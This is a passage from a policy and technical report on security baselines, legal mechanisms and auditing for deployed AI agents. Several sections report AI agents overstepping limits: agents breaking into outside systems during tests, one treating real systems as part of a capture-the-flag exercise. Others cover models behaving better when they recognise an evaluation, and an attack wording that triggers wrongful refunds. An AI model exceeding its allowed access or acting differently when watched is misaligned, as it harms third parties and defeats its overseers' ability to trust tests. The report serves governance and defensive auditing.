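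None of the 35 controls sets a number. AUT-04 requires "short-lived" credentials without giving a lifetime. RES-01 requires an organisation to stop an agent and revoke its access "within a response period appropriate to the potential impact". In Agentpedia's example, a company can stop its agent immediately, but the agent's login token keeps working for another 60 minutes. Auditors might disagree about whether that delay is acceptable for an agent that only drafts press releases, but they would agree about whether a server has `PermitRootLogin no` set.

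Some of the controls are precise even though they don't specify numbers. Under AUT-03, an agent that hands work to a second agent cannot give it more authority than the first agent has. A tester can check this by having the second agent try something the first is not allowed to do. Familusi and colleagues also recommend denying all network traffic by default, which is equally precise.

They come closest to actual values in a diagram with three sample profiles. The one for front-end programming allows access to the project's workspace and the npm registry, a public source of JavaScript packages. With the host names, a reason and an audit step added, that profile would be very close to a CIS rule.

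Huszcza admits that the draft is hard to act on. At the Black Hat security conference in August, a reader told the project's panel that the document was right but that she still did not know what to do on Monday. His answer depends on how a company uses agents:

- For coding agents on programmers' computers, start with the sandbox and the profiles.
- For an assistant that many employees share, start with authority. If everyone's requests go through one account, a request from Alice can use access meant for Bob. A sandbox does almost nothing about this.
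- For agents that act on customers or transactions, start with the means to stop them, a manual fallback and checks on the results.

Agentpedia suggested a different order for the same 35 controls, starting with an inventory of every agent and its owner. Huszcza thinks this is the wrong first step for coding agents, because an inventory achieves nothing if the agent runs on a machine that enforces no limits. The test results support him. But a company could follow either plan and still cite Agent Baseline, so for now the document works better as a list of topics to cover than as a set of defaults.

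#### Trials and later work

Kamil Potrec of Keycard, one of the drafters, applies the outcomes to past incidents in *What Must Be True When an Agent Acts* (2026), using public accounts of security evaluations that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system, an exercise known as "capture the flag". The agent was told it had no internet access, but it did, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Potrec argues that meeting the Discover outcome would have revealed the open connection and meeting the Constrain outcome would have closed it.

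He wrote this with hindsight, so it shows that the outcomes can describe the failure, but it is weaker evidence that a company following them would have prevented it. Potrec also points out that no control can fix a badly defined task. If nobody specifies where the agent may look for the flag, the controls will allow an unlimited search. He wants people to test the draft on systems that its authors did not design, and Docker asked reviewers for evidence that a control does not work or costs too much. Such tests and evidence would be more valuable than further controls.

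Agent Baseline's next publication, *The Secure Software Factory* (2026), applies the outcomes to systems in which agents turn a request into tested code. It is dated 13 October and open for comment. It describes four boundaries, around the sandbox, the network, the supply of software components, and identity and access. The agent holds no credentials. All its traffic goes through a proxy, which blocks everything by default and adds credentials to permitted requests on their way out. For example, an agent may have permission to read one service's logs for the last hour. If it tries to read another service's logs, the proxy blocks the request until a person or an automatic policy grants a new authorisation.

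This design is much more concrete than the 35 controls. Aleyner (2026), in *From baseline to Secure Software Factory*, says that it also includes a maturity model, which Huszcza had said the draft lacked. However, the model's three levels measure how independently the agents work, based on whether a developer, a fixed workflow or another agent chooses the next step. All four boundaries apply at every level, so a small company that cannot afford all four still does not know which to set up first.

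### Formats, plans and government work

Docker has also produced a format for recording what an agent may do. The *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec*, published in September by the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the format's third version. The permissions are part of the container image, the package from which the agent starts, so an organisation can sign and review them like any other part of the software. The organisation can automatically approve updates that need no additional access, but somebody has to review any that need more.

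The format resembles SCAP more than a CIS Benchmark, because whoever builds the package chooses the permissions. A community could still use it to distribute its chosen values in a form that a sandbox enforces. According to *Docker Commits to Bringing the Sandbox Kit Spec to the CNCF* (2026), Docker plans to develop the format with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after widely used open-source software for data centres. Working with the foundation could make the format less dependent on a single seller.

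A community group hosted by W3C, the web standards organisation, plans profiles named Core, Deploy and Transact, with guardrails that depend on what an agent can do. It also plans a file in which agents disclose their model, owner and software versions. Because these disclosures could be wrong if their source is unreliable, the group intends to link the file to the environment where the agent actually runs.

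NIST has no agent product to sell, and it has brought rivals together before. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, leaves the standards themselves to industry. NIST hosts meetings, writes voluntary guidelines, and researches how agents can prove their identity. In 2025, it had already proposed writing control overlays for AI systems, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. It can set some of the values a control leaves open, but it does not list the settings of a product such as Claude Code.

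The new documents on agents specify so few setting values that participants in a meeting like the one NIST hosted on Windows in 2002 would have little to reconcile.

| Effort | Authors | Type | How specific | Basis or trials | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS guides and workbook | CIS; the guides with two sellers | Adapted control framework | Safeguards interpreted for AI | Authors' experience with customers | Published April and July 2026 |
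| Agent Baseline | Three sellers | Control framework | 35 controls, no numbers | Applied to past incidents | Draft; comments closed 30 September 2026 |
| Secure Software Factory | Seven sellers | Reference design | Four boundaries, some exact defaults | Conversations with large companies | Version 1, open for comment |
| Sandbox Kit Spec | Docker | Format for permissions | Exact, but the packager chooses | Used for Docker's own kits | Version 3; move to a foundation planned |
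| W3C community group | Volunteers | Profiles and a disclosure format | Three named tiers | None yet | Planned |
| NIST initiative | US government | Guidelines and research | General aims | Develops security evaluations | Began February 2026 |

Lists of threats, such as OWASP's top ten for agentic applications, instead help a baseline's authors decide which attacks the rules should address.

### Would practitioners agree on the values?

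Sager and Henderson observed that qualified groups tend to reach similar conclusions, and this seems to be true for some agent settings too. IBM's penetration testers, OpenAI in its advice to developers, and Agent Baseline all recommend limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations. The groups behind these recommendations have different products and interests, so their agreement is some evidence that the recommendation is sound.

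They agree less about approval prompts. Familusi and colleagues argue that approving each command does not help, because the user can see the command but not what the code it starts will do. Yet OpenHands, which stops to ask for approval, overstepped far less often than other coding agents. Anthropic prefers a classifier. A community could argue about this for months, so it could first publish rules on egress and credentials, where the evidence is better, and leave most decisions about approvals to the deployer until someone has tested the alternatives side by side.

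#### Products change quickly

CIS took about five months to publish its Benchmark for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. At that pace, a community that started drafting a baseline for Claude Code in March would have finished its rule on approvals just as auto mode became the default.

Some parts of an agent deployment change more slowly. A firewall that limits a support agent to three hosts keeps working when the developer replaces the model or renames a setting. Rules of this kind can last for years, and they have the best evidence behind them. Rules about the product's own settings need a faster update process. The community could keep them in a machine-readable file, as Agent Baseline does with its controls, and rerun the checks automatically on each release. That would catch a renamed setting within about a day. People would still need weeks or months to find out whether a new feature such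 as auto mode is safer than what it replaces.

#### Sellers write the texts

The four boundaries of the Secure Software Factory closely match its authors' products. Docker sells sandboxes, Tailscale sells private networks, Socket checks software packages, and Keycard handles identity and access. Their interests may also have influenced the choice of subject. Aleyner, who works for Docker, calls the software factory one of the most common uses of agents, but Huszcza reports that very few companies run one.

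The advice may still be good. IBM's penetration testers recommended much the same limits. Familusi and colleagues write that organisations can extend their existing identity and security systems instead of buying a new platform. Companies that sell protection for agents also probably see more agent deployments than anyone except the developers.

Vendors' influence on a baseline is more likely to show in what they leave out. If agents are like the Linux servers Paul and Alsmadi studied, where a firewall brought most of the gain, a few free settings might give a small company most of the benefit. A vendor has little reason to investigate this, or to tell customers that the sandbox built into their coding agent is enough. Disclosure does not solve this, so someone with no product to sell has to be able to remove a control from the baseline.

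#### Developers know the internals

Only Anthropic knows exactly how its classifier will treat a new kind of command, and it can change the classifier without changing any setting that a customer sees. Outsiders who write a rule about auto mode therefore rely on Anthropic's description of it.

Outsiders can test the effect of many other settings, such as limits on egress, without knowing anything about the model. They also find problems that developers miss, such as the `ping` attack on Claude Code. DISA has vendors draft rules, which it then tests. The same arrangement could work for agents, provided that the baseline marks any rule supported only by the developer's claims.

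### A community for one agent product

A first baseline should probably cover one product and one use, such as Codex or Claude Code on programmers' computers. As Huszcza's three starting points show, a group that tried to cover both coding agents and shared office assistants would disagree about priorities before it chose values for any settings.

The group could be as small as the one behind the Debian Benchmark, since a first agent baseline might need only 20 rules. The mix of people matters more than the number. The group would need:

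- an engineer from the developer, who can explain the settings but cannot veto a rule
- administrators from several kinds of deployer, including a small company and one in a regulated industry
- security testers who will try to get around each rule
- a lead with no agent product to sell, who decides when the group has dealt with every comment.

The published text should list each person's employer. CIS already has the website, the procedure and staff who can lead such a group. It could also submit the result to NIST's catalogue, which would add another round of public comment.

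The developer would have to provide several things that only it can supply. The most useful is a command that reports the settings in force, as `sshd` does for OpenSSH, because an auditor who reads only one of Claude Code's settings files may misjudge which settings apply. The developer should also announce changes to defaults in advance and keep setting names stable. In return, fewer customers would ask it to justify each default separately.

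Most of the work would be in testing what the rules cost. Agents do not behave identically each time, so the group would have to repeat every task. With 20 rules, 50 ordinary programming tasks and five attempts at each, it would test every rule separately and compare the results with an unrestricted agent:

(20 + 1) × 50 × 5 = 5,250 runs

At ten minutes a run, that is 875 hours of agent time. The runs can be split across machines, but there are too many to repeat for every minor update. The group could run the full set for major versions and only the 20 audit steps for the rest. Each rule would then list the versions the group had tested it on, so administrators could see when it was out of date.

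This would not cover harmful combinations of rules, which would require further runs, or tasks unlike the 50 in the test. Administrators would still have to try the baseline on a few of their own projects before applying it to everyone, and report what broke. Neither the developer nor the sellers can produce those reports on their own, so the group needs deployers willing to publish their failures, or at least share them with a lead they trust.

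## What legal force an agent baseline could have

A community could publish a baseline for Codex or Claude Code without anyone's permission, and any company using those agents could ignore it. Governments and courts have five ways to give such a document legal weight. They can make compliance a condition of government purchases, incorporate the document into a regulation, presume that companies that follow it comply with a broader law, give those companies a defence against lawsuits, or treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

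These routes bind different parties, which matters because developers and deployers each control part of an agent's security. For example, Anthropic decides whether Claude Code's sandbox is on by default, while the customer decides whether the computer running it also holds the password to a production database.

### A condition of public purchase

A government that buys agents can make a baseline a condition of its contracts, as the US government did with its desktop settings. For agents, the contract could require the developer to certify that the product works with the baseline's limits on egress and credentials, and that updates do not change those settings. The promise about updates would have mattered in August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

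A government agency can bind its suppliers through purchase conditions and its own staff, who deploy agents, through internal orders. Neither binds a private company that never sells to the government. Such a company may not benefit from safer products either, because a developer could reserve the strict defaults for a government edition, much as computer makers did with their special builds in 2008.

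For agents, this route has not gone beyond voluntary guidance. In a forecast from early in the year, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that NIST's work on agents is not binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect, especially in finance. Federal purchasing has since become less specific, with FedRAMP dropping its named baselines in June.

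### Incorporation into a rule

A statute or regulation can make an outside document binding by naming it, without reprinting the text. Section 603A.215 of Nevada's statutes, for example, requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard. In most places, merchants follow that standard only because their contracts require it. Nevada's law applies to the merchants themselves, so a similar law could bind agent deployers directly.

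US federal agencies have less freedom, because their rules let them incorporate only a specific edition of a document. If an agency had incorporated a Claude Code baseline in March that required manual approval, companies would have had to keep using that baseline until the agency amended its regulation. Nevada's reference to the "current version" avoids this delay, but it lets a private council change the law without a legislative vote. Some state courts regard that as an unlawful transfer of legislative power.

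Incorporation could also restrict access to the law. If a regulator incorporated CIS's members-only SCAP files, people would have to pay a membership fee to read part of the law. Courts have been moving towards free access. In 2023 a US appeals court held that the non-profit Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into law, without charge, as fair use. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission was wrong to refuse the same organisation access to four European standards. Free access benefits the public but reduces the income that pays for writing standards, so a community that hopes for legal recognition should decide early how to fund itself.

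The new agent documents are not ready to be incorporated into regulations. If a regulator made Agent Baseline binding, companies would have to use "short-lived" credentials, and inspectors would have to decide what "short-lived" meant.

### Presumption of conformity in Europe

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how such a standard gains legal effect:

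1. The Commission asks one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write a standard.
2. The body's technical committee drafts it. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
3. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a manufacturer that follows the standard complies with the corresponding part of the law.

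The standard is formally voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignores it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to follow it.

#### The AI Act

The AI Act uses this mechanism for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most coding and customer-support agents fall outside that class. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

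Of the three standards most relevant to agents, only EN 18286 is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the Act, and it took legal effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The two unfinished standards are CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, and *prEN 18229-1*, on logging.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
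|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Reached the enquiry stage in May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Reached the enquiry stage in May 2026; publication listed for May 2027 |

A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so a company could meet it and still ship an agent with unrestricted network access. EN 18286 is also available only after purchase, despite the court's ruling on access to standards.

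#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* comes closer to a baseline. It requires manufacturers to supply software and connected devices with a "secure by default configuration", based on an assessment of the risks. Manufacturers and business customers can agree otherwise only for tailor-made products. The Act probably covers a coding agent that people install on their computers, but not a support agent that a shop builds for its own use, because the shop does not put it on the market.

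The Act does not specify which settings are secure. OpenAI would have a good case that Codex's settings are, because Codex blocks network access by default on a programmer's computer. Claude Code leaves its sandbox off and relies on a classifier, and Anthropic could argue that this protects users just as well. A baseline with test results would help a regulator judge that argument. The baseline would create a presumption of conformity only if one of the three European standards bodies adopted its contents and the Commission cited the resulting standard.

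The timetable is tight. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline lists further standards for 30 October 2027, which would give manufacturers six weeks to apply them. The Commission has also adjusted the deadlines for some standards because of "procedural and technical complexities".

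One standard could serve both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, authorities will also treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. Both sets of requirements apply to the product's supplier, so a manufacturer is not in breach if a customer turns the sandbox off after installation.

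### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Ohio created one in 2018 for businesses that hold personal data. Suppose an online shop's support agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, and the customer sues, claiming that the shop lacked reasonable security. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the shop has a defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

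The law names the acceptable frameworks, including several from NIST, the ISO 27000 family and the CIS Controls, but not the CIS Benchmarks. A business that applied only a baseline would not qualify, although the baseline could help it prove that it followed the part of the Controls on secure configuration. That can be difficult to prove. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth notes in *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* that the business bears the burden of proof, and that many of the frameworks are written in general terms and tend not to have formal certification. A scan showing that the agent could reach only three approved hosts would be much easier to present in court.

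The law refers to the current version of each framework and gives businesses a year to adapt to a new version. It also takes account of a business's size and resources, so a small shop does not have to meet the same standard as a bank.

However, the law protects only against tort claims (claims for wrongful harm) over breaches of personal data. Hunton Andrews Kurth points out that it does not cover breach of contract or violations of other statutes. It also would not help a company whose agent deleted a client's database, because it defines a breach as someone accessing and acquiring data.

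The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* applies to both developers and deployers, and it names NIST's profile for generative AI. Following the profile is not a complete defence. A company can escape liability if it substantially complies with the profile, or another recognised AI risk framework, and discovers its own violation through an internal review. It can also escape liability if it finds the violation through adversarial testing, whether or not it follows a framework.

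This rewards companies for looking for problems, which a baseline alone does not do. But the Texas law mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as developing AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Leaving an agent with too many credentials does not violate the law, so deployers have little need for its defence where hardening is concerned. A useful safe harbour for agents would combine Texas's coverage of deployers with a security duty, and would protect companies against claims over both damaged and leaked data.

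### Evidence of reasonable care

Courts can use a baseline without any new statute. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published baseline is evidence of which precautions practitioners knew about and considered practical.

The leading American case on common practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugboats were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply one, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the tugs' owner liable. Hand wrote that courts decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

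A deployer that runs an agent with permission checks bypassed therefore cannot rely on many others doing the same. A company that follows every rule in a baseline has good evidence of care, but under the same case a court can still find that it should have taken a further cheap precaution.

Hand later put the reasoning into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

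B < P × L

Suppose that restricting an agent's outbound network access costs a company $3,000 a year in setup and failed tasks, and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 million leak from 1% to 0.2%. The restriction avoids an expected loss of $8,000 a year (0.8% × $1 million), which is more than it costs, so a court that applied the formula would probably expect the company to adopt it. These figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. A community that measured how many tasks each rule disrupts would supply part of B.

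Negligence law applies to both developers and deployers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal found that the airline, as the deployer, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

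The drawback of relying on negligence law is that a company learns what a court considers reasonable only after the harm, and another court may disagree. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which leaves the parties with whatever their contracts provide.

### The gap in the frontier laws

The new American state laws on advanced AI use none of these routes to regulate everyday agent settings. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe their main duties:

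| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

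New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that deleted a small company's customer orders would do far less harm than that. The mistake would probably also be the company's own, since it chose the agent's credentials and turned off its approval prompts.

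#### The European inquiry

This year's best-known containment failures happened at AI developers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. It asked both companies for documents, found their voluntary answers insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One of the topics was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

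Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the law covers such research. If they are right, a developer could owe more care to a customer who installs its agent than to a stranger whose systems the agent attacks during a test.

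American guidance covers the same test environments but is not binding. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that three federal bodies advised developers in October to strengthen their sandboxes, write policies for shutting tests down and avoid relying solely on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. The advice applies equally well to a company that runs agents on its own network, but it is addressed to frontier developers.

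#### Dividing the duties

A law based on a baseline could assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant setting. The developer would ship the agreed defaults, provide a way to see which settings are in force, and announce changes in advance. The deployer would be responsible for the credentials it supplies, the networks it opens and any default it loosens. If an update changed a default without notice, the developer would be responsible for the result. If the deployer had notice and did nothing, it might share responsibility.

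The EU already divides supervision in a similar way. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose model and software come from the same corporate group, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise companies outside the group that deploy those systems. If a Spanish recruitment firm used a high-risk agent that Anthropic had built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise Anthropic and a Spanish authority would supervise the firm. A shared baseline would let the two authorities start from the same list of settings.

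### Whether the law should rely on a baseline

The main benefit of a recognised baseline is that it would make legal requirements clearer. When a statute requires "appropriate" security, a small shop has to guess what a judge will accept or pay a consultant for an estimate. With a baseline, the shop could limit its support agent to three hosts and the current customer's records, keep proof that the limits work, and know roughly whether it complies. Small companies stand to gain more than large ones, which can afford to develop their own standards.

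This benefit depends on the baseline being good. It also depends on how companies implement the rules, which is why the survey of 18 security studies predicted little benefit from laws that require specific controls. Lawmakers can partly address this problem by requiring results instead. For example, the rule "a request to an unlisted host must fail" is harder to satisfy only on paper than "the company must have a firewall".

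Companies may also treat the legal minimum as all they need to promise, as FedRAMP found with its fixed frequencies. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can demand more than common practice, which provides some protection against this. A safe harbour weakens that protection by design. A legislature could restore some of it by denying the defence to a company that knew of a specific danger the baseline did not cover.

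Outdated settings are a bigger problem for agents than for servers. Ohio's one-year period is reasonable for frameworks that change slowly, but it is too long for the settings of a product like Claude Code. Binding regulations should therefore contain only durable rules, such as restricted egress and minimal credentials. A safe harbour can refer to faster-changing product settings with less risk, because it is voluntary and companies can choose another recognised framework if the baseline becomes outdated.

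There is already a danger that established companies will write the standards that serve as their own legal defence. Three sellers wrote Agent Baseline, and the Texas law accepts any "nationally or internationally recognized" AI risk framework without specifying who decides which frameworks qualify. In Europe, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the standards committee's experts worked for. The Commission argues that its review of finished standards is a safeguard, but a reviewer who sees only the final text may not notice a rule that the committee left out.

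Companies have to take part because they know the products, but a legislature can still set conditions for giving their work legal effect. It could recognize a baseline only if contributors disclose their employers and the lead is independent. It should also be able to withdraw recognition. In the EU, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict it or remove it from the Official Journal.

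## What an auditor could verify about a deployed agent

A company that relies on a baseline in court or in a sales pitch has to prove that it followed the baseline. An auditor can check, in order of increasing difficulty, that the required settings are present, that the limits block what they should when someone tries to cross them, and that the agent behaves acceptably within those limits.

### Auditing a support agent

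Take the online shop's support agent again, and suppose the shop makes four claims about it. An auditor could check them like this:

| Claim | Settings | Limit test | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can contact only three hosts | Read the firewall's rules | Request a page from a fourth host | Look for other people's data in replies sent through the helpdesk |
| It can open only the current customer's records | Read the permissions of its credential | Use the credential to request another customer's order | See whether it gives order details to someone posing as the customer |
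| It cannot request a refund above $50 | Read the limit in the refund system | Request a refund of $51 | See whether it splits a large refund into several small ones |
| It follows the shop's refund policy | Check that its instructions contain the policy | None, because no system enforces the policy | Compare its decisions in test conversations with the policy |

An automated scan can check every item in the settings column if it can read the firewall and the refund system as well as the agent's own files. Scripts can also run the limit tests by sending the requests directly from the agent's server with the agent's credential. Each test needs a control, such as a request to a permitted host that should succeed. If both requests fail, the network may be down. A few attempts are enough, but they cover only the routes the auditor thought to try.

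Reading settings without testing them can leave serious mistakes undetected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline environment to the internet. Requesting a public web page from inside the test environment before starting the agent would probably have revealed the mistake.

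### What the company has to provide

Behaviour tests on the live system could make the agent pay out real money or leak real addresses. The auditor therefore needs a replica with invented customers but the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions. The auditor should run harmless tests of the agent's limits on both systems, because a replica with a stricter firewall would make the live agent look safer than it is.

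The auditor also needs a history of the settings. If a developer switched off approval prompts on 3 March and stored a production password on the same computer on 10 March, the dangerous combination began on 10 March, even if no alert marked it. Salomon and colleagues recommend recording this exposure window, the affected agents and credentials, and the date somebody last verified the problem. They would close a finding only after a new test of every affected configuration or an explicit decision to accept the risk. A drop in alerts is not enough, because an agent with the same access may do something different next time.

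An auditor could also compute measures from logs of the agent's actions. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, proposes several, including an unsafe action rate and the time it takes to contain an incident. Because an attacker might tamper with the logs, the auditor should also compare them with records that the agent cannot alter. If the shop's log contains 410 refunds and its payment provider's contains 412, the two missing from the shop's log need to be explained.

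Complete logs are hard to assemble, even for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that Anthropic noticed in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. An auditor who had received only the original 141,000 could not have found the fourth incident. Auditors should therefore ask for a list of every place where the agent runs and choose their own samples.

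### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose that the auditor runs 300 test conversations and the agent makes no wrongful refund. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

At 10,000 comparable decisions a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 wrongful refunds a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean trials.

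Even the 1% bound is too optimistic if the trials resemble each other. An auditor might write 30 conversations and have software reword each one ten times. If the agent responds the same way to all ten versions, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3/30, or 10%, which would allow 1,000 failures a day. If its responses to the ten versions are only partly alike, the bound lies between 1% and 10%.

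The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker will deliberately choose ones that don't. Suppose that one wording in a thousand persuades the agent to pay a wrongful refund. A random sample of 300 wordings would miss it 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), but an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly. This is why CAISI's tailored attacks succeeded so much more often than the known ones. An auditor should report such attacks separately from the ordinary trials and state how much time the testers had, because a result such as "two specialists found no successful attack in 40 hours" is useful but doesn't give a failure rate.

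This uncertainty matters less when enforced limits cap the losses. With a working limit of $50 per refund, 100 wrongful refunds cost at most $5,000. If the refund system also capped the agent's total refunds at $1,000 a day, the shop would know its maximum daily loss from refunds without running more trials.

### What outside reviewers could not establish about Claude

A wrongful refund is easy to recognise, but testing for behaviour that a model might hide is much harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

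In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models.

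Auditing is harder because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In March, METR (2026) warned that this might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6. The August report lists the possibility among its limitations. The shop's auditor has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the model may recognise that the customers are invented. Replaying old emails with the names changed would reduce this risk but not remove it.

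Reviewers can do more when the evidence is a record they can check. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". They agreed with the claim, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. If they had relied on Anthropic's report alone, they would probably have disagreed. A simple pass would have hidden the weakness of the report's support for its conclusion.

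Anthropic has since given METR much more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This access helps the evaluators more than it helps the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI speeds up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

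An auditor can test whether a deployed agent's request to an unlisted host fails. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" has run ahead of the science, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She is right about that question, and a baseline audit should not claim to answer it, but her objection has little force against the host test.

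### When an audit expires

An audit describes one combination of model, tools, instructions and credentials. When the shop changes any of them, some of the evidence lapses:

| Change | Settings | Limit tests | Behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Record the version | Still valid if the limits are outside the model | Repeat |
| New tool | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| New instruction | Record the text | Still valid | Repeat |
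| New credential | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat if the agent gains access |

The shop may not notice every change. If it requests a model by a general name instead of an exact version, the developer can replace the model without changing the shop's settings. An outside company that runs one of the agent's tools can also change what the tool does. Reviews can fall behind new releases too. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5, so METR's October review of that report could not settle the risk from the new model.

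A yearly audit can be out of date within months. A company that passed one in March with Claude Code's default settings would have had a different approval system by the end of August. Yearly audits do have a predictable cost and give specialists time to look closely, and Illinois will require them for large frontier developers from 2028.

Auditing after each change avoids this gap but takes a lot of time. If a person needs five minutes to judge each of 300 conversations, one round takes 25 hours. A company that edits its agent's instructions every week would need 1,300 hours a year. That workload would soon tempt it to stop counting most edits as changes that require an audit.

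Settings and limits are easy to check continuously, since a script can try to connect to an unlisted host every hour. Continuous checks of behaviour can only search the logs for signs of trouble after the fact.

The shop could sensibly combine them by running the settings checks and limit tests every night and repeating the behaviour trials after a new model, a new tool or a substantial new instruction. Once a year, an outside auditor would compare the change and test records. If the shop had changed models six times but run only four rounds of trials, the auditor would report the discrepancy.

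### The certificates on sale

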